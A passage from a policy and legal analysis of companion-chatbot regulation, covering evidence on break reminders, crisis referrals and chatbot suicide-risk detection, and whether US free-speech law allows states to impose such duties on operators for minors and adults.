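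Interruptions seem to work better when people ask for them. David Grüning, Frederik Riedel and Philipp Lorenz-Spreen (2023) studied 280 users of *one sec*, an app that makes people wait briefly before opening social media and then lets them turn back. Over six weeks, users turned back 36% of the time and tried to open the apps less often as the weeks went by. They had installed *one sec* because they wanted to cut down, so the study provides little evidence about people who don't. Still, it suggests that a limit the user chooses could achieve much more than a notice the state imposes on everybody.

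### Whether crisis lines and automated referrals help

Crisis protocols are based on the assumption that crisis lines help. In *An Evaluation of Crisis Hotline Outcomes* (2007), Madelyn Gould and colleagues assessed 1,085 suicidal callers in the United States at the beginning and end of their calls and found that their intent to die fell during the call. Among the 380 callers the researchers reached some weeks later, hopelessness and psychological pain had fallen further, but about 43% had thought about suicide again since calling, and nearly 3% had attempted it.

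Without a comparison group, researchers cannot tell how many callers would have recovered anyway, particularly since people often call when a crisis is near its worst and many crises pass. Researchers could not reasonably create such a group by leaving half the calls unanswered. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (2020), a systematic review by Adam Hoffberg and colleagues, found generally encouraging results, but most of the studies were vulnerable to bias. Crisis lines probably help many callers, but the size of the benefit is unclear.

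Users also have to act on a referral for it to help. Adam Jaroszewski, Robert Morris and Matthew Nock (2019) tested a way to encourage this on Koko, an online peer-support service that used software to identify users in crisis. They randomly assigned these users to receive either the usual list of crisis services or the list plus a short automated exchange. The exchange asked what might stop them from contacting a service and responded to their worries, such as what would happen on the call. Users who received it were 23% more likely to report a few hours later that they had used a crisis service.

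This is the most useful trial for anyone drafting a crisis protocol, because it compared two kinds of automated referral. It relied on users who answered the follow-up, and it measured whether they sought help, not whether they survived. But it suggests that a chatbot should ask hesitant users why they don't want to call before giving them the number again. Current models can handle that exchange far more flexibly than Koko's software could in 2019. The "additional intervention" that Oregon requires could take this form.

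### How well chatbots recognize suicidal users

OpenAI's own tests show rapid improvement. In an automated test in October 2025, its updated GPT-5 model behaved as the company wanted in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. Clinicians who reviewed 630 responses found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the updated model than from GPT-4o, the model in the first California lawsuits. OpenAI also estimated that its newest models remained more than 95% reliable in long conversations, where its safeguards had previously weakened.

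OpenAI chose the conversations because they were hard, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower. The company also defined the desired behaviour itself. Clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a response was acceptable, so reasonable clinicians would disagree about some of the "failures". The test measured what the model wrote, which may not predict what the user did next.

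Questions about suicide that carry intermediate risk are especially difficult for chatbots. In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, Ryan McBain and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots 30 questions, 100 times each, after clinicians had rated how risky each question would be to answer. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the safest questions directly and never answered the most dangerous ones. For questions of intermediate risk, how often the chatbots answered did not follow the clinicians' ratings. The terminally ill adult's questions are likely to fall in this middle range, though newer models have replaced those tested.

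In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of safeguards for users aged 13 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute, an independent tester that belongs to Common Sense Media, ran more than 4,000 prompts in total, using the same prompts and the same kinds of accounts before and after the launch. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where the testers thought it should have. Some protections had become worse, although ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual role-play.

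The alerts to parents performed worst. On more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, explicit talk of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating produced no alert. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes a tester who posed as a 13-year-old and talked for 15 minutes about harming herself, and another who wrote about needing to make a plan "to end it". Neither conversation triggered an alert. Alerts came only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, so the institute suspected that the system responds more to a user's history than to the severity of a message.

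OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). Adults posing as teenagers on new accounts may also look different to the system from real teenagers with long histories. A system that waits for more evidence will alarm fewer parents over a song lyric or a school essay, but it will miss a child who first mentions suicide on the night she attempts it. The testers counted missed alerts but did not measure how often the system wrongly alerts real users' parents, so we cannot tell from their results where OpenAI should set the threshold for alerts.

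The institute also found that accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version, even after the tester claimed to be 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. So the 15-year-old could lose all these protections by giving a false birthday, at least until operators receive a reliable age signal.

### What false alarms would cost

False alarms become a bigger problem when a person has to deal with each one. Suppose a chatbot has a billion weekly users, of whom 1.5 million are in a suicidal crisis. Its classifier detects 90% of them, as in the earlier example of 100,000 users, but wrongly flags only one in a thousand of the other users, a tenth of the rate in that example.

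- It correctly flags 1,500,000 × 0.9 = 1,350,000 people.
- It wrongly flags 998,500,000 × 0.001 = 998,500 people.
- It misses 150,000 people who are in crisis.

Over 40% of the 2.35 million flags are false alarms. If human reviewers spent five minutes on each flag, they would need about 196,000 hours a week, the full-time work of some 4,900 people. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material it receives. At the one-in-a-hundred rate in the earlier example, there would be about ten million false alarms a week, and reviewers would spend most of their time reading the private messages of people who were not in danger.

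Automatic referrals need no reviewer. For responses that involve another person, adults could decide in advance who should hear about a crisis. In February 2026, OpenAI announced plans for a "trusted contact" feature that would let an adult name someone for ChatGPT to notify when the user may need support. False alarms would still happen, but they would go to someone the user had chosen.

### How the findings affect each justification

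Teenagers' higher rate of suicidal thoughts and the failures of ChatGPT for Teens give some support to the argument from immaturity, but there are hardly any direct comparisons with adults. A state may reasonably protect children before the evidence is complete, but it should then measure the results. If break reminders do as little as TikTok's prompt did, a legislature that thinks four hours a night is dangerous has reason to prefer a time limit, with exceptions that parents can control.

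When users' ability to choose is impaired, the findings favour crisis protocols that do more than display a hotline number. The Koko trial supports adding a conversation about the user's reluctance to seek help. The disclosure experiments justify an initial notice for anyone who might mistake a chatbot for a person, but give almost no support to repeating it to users who already know they are talking to a chatbot.

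The year-long studies are the closest thing to evidence about a user's later self. They suggest that heavy use may make some people's lives slightly worse, but the effect is too small and uncertain to justify restricting adults who object. It does give people a reason to want limits of their own, and the results from *one sec* users show that such limits can work. Shi and colleagues found a shift in preferences that complicates any appeal to later regret, because a person who gradually comes to prefer an AI confidant may never regret it.

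OpenAI's own automated score on difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and delusions rose from 27% to 92% between two versions of GPT-5 released within months of each other. This doesn't prove that earlier versions injured anyone, but it makes it hard for a company to argue that it could not have done better. It also strengthens the case for requiring operators to take reasonable care not to affirm the 50-year-old's delusions.

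The evidence supports hard paternalism least. Sarah Conly's conditions require that a measure work and do more good than harm, and nobody has shown that repeated reminders do either. In the trials, companions have small or no average effects on adults, and some lonely people seem to benefit. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo give a plausible reason to fear that reminders will hurt the most isolated. A trial could change this, but for now New York and Washington are making the 40-year-old read notices whose benefit to her is unproven.

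## What free speech law allows for minors and for adults

An operator could challenge the notices New York requires every three hours by arguing that the state is forcing it to speak. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech against state legislatures as well as Congress, so New York would have to name the interest its law serves and show that the law fits that interest. A court can therefore strike down a law whose justification is weak.

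### Three levels of scrutiny

The kind of speech and the kind of burden determine how closely a law must fit its purpose. Under strict scrutiny, the state must prove that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which usually means no less restrictive measure would work. Under intermediate scrutiny, the law must advance a substantial interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The lightest test, from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), lets a state require companies to disclose purely factual, uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome.

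Judges generally apply strict scrutiny to content-based laws, which are laws that depend on what the speech is about. They apply the two lighter tests to commercial speech, such as advertisements and product labels. A companion chatbot is hard to classify because the user pays for it, but the conversation may be about something personal, such as her divorce.

Courts readily accept that a state may try to protect children, prevent suicide or stop deception. They are much more suspicious when it restricts speech because adults might use the information badly. Virginia once barred pharmacists from advertising drug prices, partly for fear that customers would choose cheap pharmacists over careful ones. In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976), the Supreme Court rejected this "highly paternalistic approach" and preferred to assume that people can judge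 their own interests if well enough informed. Mill would have agreed, and under both his theory and American law, a state can inform adults far more easily than it can take something away from them.

### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

All of this assumes that the law burdens somebody's speech. In the Garcia case, Character.AI argued that the First Amendment barred every private injury claim against it, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. Judge Anne Conway disagreed in May 2025. The company had compared its chatbot to other protected media without explaining why words that a language model strings together are speech, and she was not prepared to hold at that stage of the case that they are. She did let the company raise its users' right to receive speech.

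Her ruling left the question open, and the parties settled before she had to return to it. No later court appears to have decided it. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that if a government may restrict a physical product, it may also restrict the digital counterpart. FIRE, a free speech group, argues that the state has no more power to regulate chatbot speech it considers misleading or harmful than it has to regulate any other expression.

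Even if courts agreed with the states that a chatbot's output is not protected speech, a notice that the legislature orders a company to display would still be compelled speech. Users would also still have their own interest in reading what a chatbot writes, much as readers do in a book whose author is dead.

### What California's committees expected

California's legislators considered these problems before they passed SB 243. In *SB 243* (2025), an analysis of the bill's July 2025 draft, the Assembly Committee on Judiciary predicted that the AI-status reminder would probably be upheld under *Zauderer* because it is factual and the state has a substantial interest in preventing confusion. The committee warned only that courts might ask whether repeating the reminder every three hours was too burdensome.

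The committee was more worried about the annual reports. The draft required operators to count how often users expressed suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject first. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit had applied strict scrutiny and blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. The committee thought a court might also apply strict scrutiny to counts of suicidal conversations, although it considered the state's interest in preventing suicide clearly compelling. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 243* (2025) repeated the concern about both the reports and the notices. The final law requires operators to report how many crisis referrals they issued, which is closer to counting their own safety notices than to classifying what users said.

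The Electronic Frontier Foundation had broader objections, according to the Judiciary Committee's summary. The group expected courts to apply strict scrutiny to the draft's ban on unpredictable rewards and on encouraging more use, which covered adults, and doubted that chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify restricting them. It also considered the crisis protocol requirement content-based because talk of suicide triggers the protocol. It accepted that preventing suicide is probably a compelling interest, but thought the requirement was too vague for operators to know what protocol would be sufficient. The legislature dropped the limits on engagement design before passing the bill but kept the protocol requirement.

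### Rules that protect minors

The closest decided cases concern social media and pornography. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, brought the Colorado, Virginia and Ohio cases. Most of the rulings are preliminary. A judge who blocks a law at this stage has found that the challenger will probably win, but the state may still win later.

| State | Rule | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
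| Texas | Age checks on websites with a large share of pornography | Supreme Court upheld it, June 2025 |
| Colorado | Notices to minors about social media's effects on health, after an hour's use in a day or late at night, repeated every 30 minutes | Federal judge blocked it, November 2025 |
| Virginia | One hour a day on each platform for under-16s, unless a parent changes the limit | Federal judge blocked it, February 2026 |
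| Ohio | Parental consent before under-16s join social media | Sixth Circuit overturned an order blocking it, June 2026 |
| California (SB 976) | No personalized feeds for minors without parental consent, and a default limit of an hour a day on feeds | Federal judge refused to block it, August 2026 |

In the Texas case, *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny. Minors have no right to see material that is obscene for them, so the state may keep them away from it. The Court treated the age check as an incidental burden on adults. The ruling helps states defend age checks for sexual role-play. It helps less with New York's second law, which also requires an age check before a chatbot may offer an opinion or remember a previous conversation, because minors do have a right to hear opinions.

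Judge Patricia Tolliver Giles relied on minors' rights when she blocked Virginia's time limit. According to the law firm DLA Piper, she accepted that the state has a compelling interest in protecting children from excessive social media use, citing evidence of addiction, anxiety and self-harm. But the law was content-based because it exempted platforms for news, sports and games, and it failed strict scrutiny. Its age checks burdened everyone, and Virginia could have relied on parental controls, limits on phones in schools, or public education instead. She also objected to restricting minors' access to protected speech by default until a parent stepped in. Bissell adds in *Court Hits Pause on Virginia’s Social Media Restrictions for Minors* that the judge thought the law limited adults' access too.

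California's SB 1119 similarly limits sessions to one hour and daily use to two hours by default, and only a parent can extend those limits. If chatbot conversations count as protected speech, an operator could challenge SB 1119 with nearly every step of the Virginia judge's argument.

The Sixth Circuit also applied strict scrutiny and ruled for Ohio. NetChoice had relied on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's restrictions on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state's studies showed little effect. The majority thought Ohio's evidence was better. The judges cited the Surgeon General and researchers who had found a "potentially significant connection" between social media and harms such as depression, and called the link "neither novel nor implausible", in a passage Mike Masnick quotes on the technology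 blog Techdirt. The majority also thought NetChoice was the wrong party to assert children's rights, but decided the speech question anyway.

Masnick objects that the Surgeon General's report admits it has no proof that social media causes the harm, and describes real benefits for some teenagers. His criticism is fair because the court claimed to be applying the strictest test, which the dissenting judge, Kevin Ritz, thought the law plainly failed. The evidence about minors is even thinner for companion chatbots. A state defending a chatbot law would do much better before a court that asked whether the harm is plausible, as the Sixth Circuit did, than before one that insisted on proof of causation.

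Judge Edward Davila avoided the argument over evidence by finding that a personalized feed is probably not expression. Stanciuc (2026) reports his reasoning in *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech*. A platform recommends cat videos because it predicts that the user will watch them, not because it holds a view about cats, so the feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". Deciding to bar self-harm content, by contrast, is a value judgment that the First Amendment protects.

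The distinction could matter a great deal for companion chatbots, but their features fall on both sides of it. A system that emails a user because it predicts she will come back, or times "one more thing" to keep her talking, looks like Davila's mirror. A persona that someone wrote, or a company's decision about how its chatbot should discuss death, looks much more like a value judgment. On this reasoning, a state has more freedom to regulate engagement design than to dictate what a chatbot may say about suicide. But unlike a feed, which selects other people's posts, a chatbot produces sentences, and a judge might well find those harder to dismiss as computation.

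Of the rules courts have considered, Colorado's notices are the closest to a break reminder. *Colorado’s Mandatory Social Media “Warning Labels” Are Unconstitutional* (Goldman, 2025) explains that Judge William Martínez refused to apply the lenient *Zauderer* test because the notices did far more than propose a sale and made companies give an opinion about how social media affects young people's health. The law failed strict scrutiny because Colorado could have informed minors itself or offered companies incentives to do so. Colorado has appealed, according to NetChoice (2026). Oregon's and California's break reminders for minors are easier to defend because they come less often and don't have to mention health, though an operator could still argue that "take a break" is advice rather than fact.

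A rule can also fail because companies cannot tell what it prohibits. Arkansas's Act 900 barred platforms from practices that "evoke any addiction or compulsive behaviors" in minors, and listed engagement with "online bots that appear human" as one example. A federal judge found the provision void for vagueness in April 2026 (Goldman, 2026, *Court Enjoins Another Arkansas Segregate-and-Suppress Law*). But the Ninth Circuit had rejected a similar vagueness challenge to California's SB 976 in 2025, because that law defined an addictive feed without relying on the word "addictive".

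This helps Washington's limits on manipulation, which describe particular acts, such as pretending to be lonely when a minor tries to leave. Appeals from Washington go to the Ninth Circuit. New York's ban on flattering minors is more open to challenge, because an operator has to guess where encouragement becomes flattery.

### Minnesota's labels for every user

Minnesota's law is a better guide to adults' rights because it applies to users of all ages. Since July 1, 2026, social media platforms have had to show a mental health warning at each sign-in that stays up until the user acknowledges it. In May, Minnesota Lawyer (2026) quoted versions that included the 988 crisis line number and a statement that it can be hard to stop scrolling. The state has replaced at least one set of its guidelines, so the current wording may differ.

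NetChoice sued on April 29. It argues that Minnesota is forcing websites to deliver a contested message that the state could deliver itself. In its summary of the case, it also objects that the law treats adults as if they can't be trusted to speak online without a warning, and calls this a "backdoor" to controlling speech (NetChoice, 2026).

Minnesota's *Brief in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2026) argues that each sign-in is a commercial transaction, because users exchange their data and attention for the service, and that the state's label is therefore like a warning at a shop counter. The state concedes that studies have not definitively proved that social media causes harm. Its label refers only to what "some studies have shown", and the state considers that correlation uncontroversial even if the cause is disputed. Minnesota cites an interest in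 its citizens' health and in keeping companies' assurances from misleading them.

For adults, the argument about misleading assurances is the stronger one, because it justifies the label as a correction and leaves the decision to the user. For its health argument, the brief relies on *Posadas de Puerto Rico Associates v. Tourism Company* (1986), in which the Supreme Court let Puerto Rico restrict casino advertising to reduce residents' demand for gambling. The Court abandoned most of that deference to lawmakers in *44 Liquormart v. Rhode Island* (1996), where it struck down a ban on advertising liquor prices. Several justices wrote that a state should not keep people ignorant for what it takes to be their own good. A label doesn't keep anyone ignorant, but a state still cannot count on *Posadas* to defend a label meant to make adults use a lawful product less.

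No judge had blocked the law when it took effect, but the attorney general was not enforcing it while the challenge continued (MPR News, 2026). In August the state was still asking the judge to dismiss the suit, according to MediaPost's *Minnesota Presses Judge To Reject Challenge To Warning Label Mandate* (2026), and the judge does not appear to have ruled since. NetChoice has since filed similar suits against California's warning-label law, as *‘No 1st Amend exception for CA’* (Bilyk, 2026) reported in October, and against New York's, which it announced in *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026).

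### No direct challenge to a companion chatbot law

Nobody appears to have challenged a companion chatbot law in court by early December 2026, though AI companies have sued over other AI laws. Elon Musk's xAI has challenged Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, largely on First Amendment and equal protection grounds, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. It also failed to block Minnesota's ban on software that makes fake nude images, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. In March 2026 a federal judge in California treated a requirement that AI developers publish summaries of their training data as a regulation of commercial speech, which helps any state defending a required factual notice.

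The lack of challenges to chatbot laws may simply reflect timing. The laws already in force require little of operators, while Washington's and Oregon's laws and New York's second law take effect on January 1, 2027. NetChoice sued Virginia shortly before the state's time limit was due to start.

### Which duties to adults would probably survive

Any forecast of how courts would treat these rules for adults is an inference from cases about other products, and it could change if an appeals court decides that chatbot output is not speech.

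An AI-status reminder at the start of a conversation looks legally safest. It is true and undisputed, and it prevents a kind of deception that has already hurt people. California and Oregon tie the requirement closely to preventing that deception, since they require the reminder for adults only when a reasonable person would be misled. New York can also cite *Volokh v. James* (2025), in which the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state, treated a duty to disclose content moderation policies as commercial. The main risk is that a judge will, like Martínez, define commercial speech so narrowly that hardly any notice inside a conversation qualifies.

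Repeating the notice every three hours is harder to justify, since the contented 40-year-old is not confused. The rule would probably survive anyway, because *Zauderer* requires only that a notice be reasonably related to its purpose and not too burdensome. In *American Beverage Association v. San Francisco* (2019), the Ninth Circuit blocked a health warning that had to fill a fifth of every soda advertisement, after the city's own expert had said that half that size would be enough. One line every three hours takes up a far smaller share of a conversation. A requirement to repeat it every ten minutes would be hard to defend, especially if nobody had tested whether it helped.

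Washington's ban on chatbots claiming to be human is doubtful on free speech grounds when an adult has asked the chatbot to pretend, because the state is then suppressing fiction that misleads nobody.

A court might apply strict scrutiny to a rule requiring crisis referrals, because the subject of the conversation triggers them. But the state's interest in preventing suicide is as compelling as any, and a referral adds a phone number to the conversation without removing anything. In *Maryland Shall Issue v. Anne Arundel County* (2024), the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit let a county require gun shops to give customers suicide prevention leaflets, which it treated as factual safety advice connected with a sale. A state could not easily replace the referral with its own advertising, as the Colorado judge suggested for health notices, because only the operator knows when the 23-year-old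 is talking about death.

A duty to urge adults to take breaks looks hard to defend. None of the four states imposes one, and Colorado lost a similar case even though its notices were for children, whom courts are most willing to protect. For an adult who is neither deceived nor ill, the state would have to argue that the advice is good for her, and courts distrust that kind of interest most. The duty could be easier to defend if it required a factual notice, such as "You have been chatting for three hours," rather than an opinion about how she should spend her evening, such as "consider stopping."

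A duty to suppress talk of suicide is even harder to defend. The nearest precedent is *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), about a Minnesota nurse who had posed online as a suicidal woman and urged people to kill themselves. The state's Supreme Court accepted that the government has a compelling interest in preserving life, but it struck down the bans on advising and encouraging suicide because they covered too much speech. It kept the ban on assisting suicide, which can cover instructions that enable a particular person to die.

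California's SB 243 requires a protocol to prevent chatbots from producing suicide content, a phrase broad enough to cover a widow's conversation about her husband's death or a dying patient's questions. That requirement seems vulnerable when applied to adults. Washington's rule against describing methods is much closer to the ban that survived, while its rule against encouragement resembles one that did not. In December 2025, a federal judge blocked Arkansas's Act 901. The *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) describes how the act made platforms liable for designs that they should have known would cause "a user", of any age, to attempt suicide or become addicted.

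The First Amendment restrains the government, not companies, so a chatbot operator may still refuse to discuss suicide with anyone. After the lawsuits of 2025 and 2026, many operators will probably be more cautious than a legislature could require, and a terminally ill adult they refused would have no constitutional complaint against them.

States have more room to regulate when the adult makes the decision. In *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let householders order a company to stop sending them mail that they themselves considered sexually provocative. The Court held that nobody has a right to press even good ideas on an unwilling recipient. A law that required companion chatbots to let a user leave when she says goodbye, or to keep to a time limit she had set for herself, could rest on the same principle. The state would be enforcing the user's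 own wishes, and it would not have to prove to a judge that it knew better than she did.
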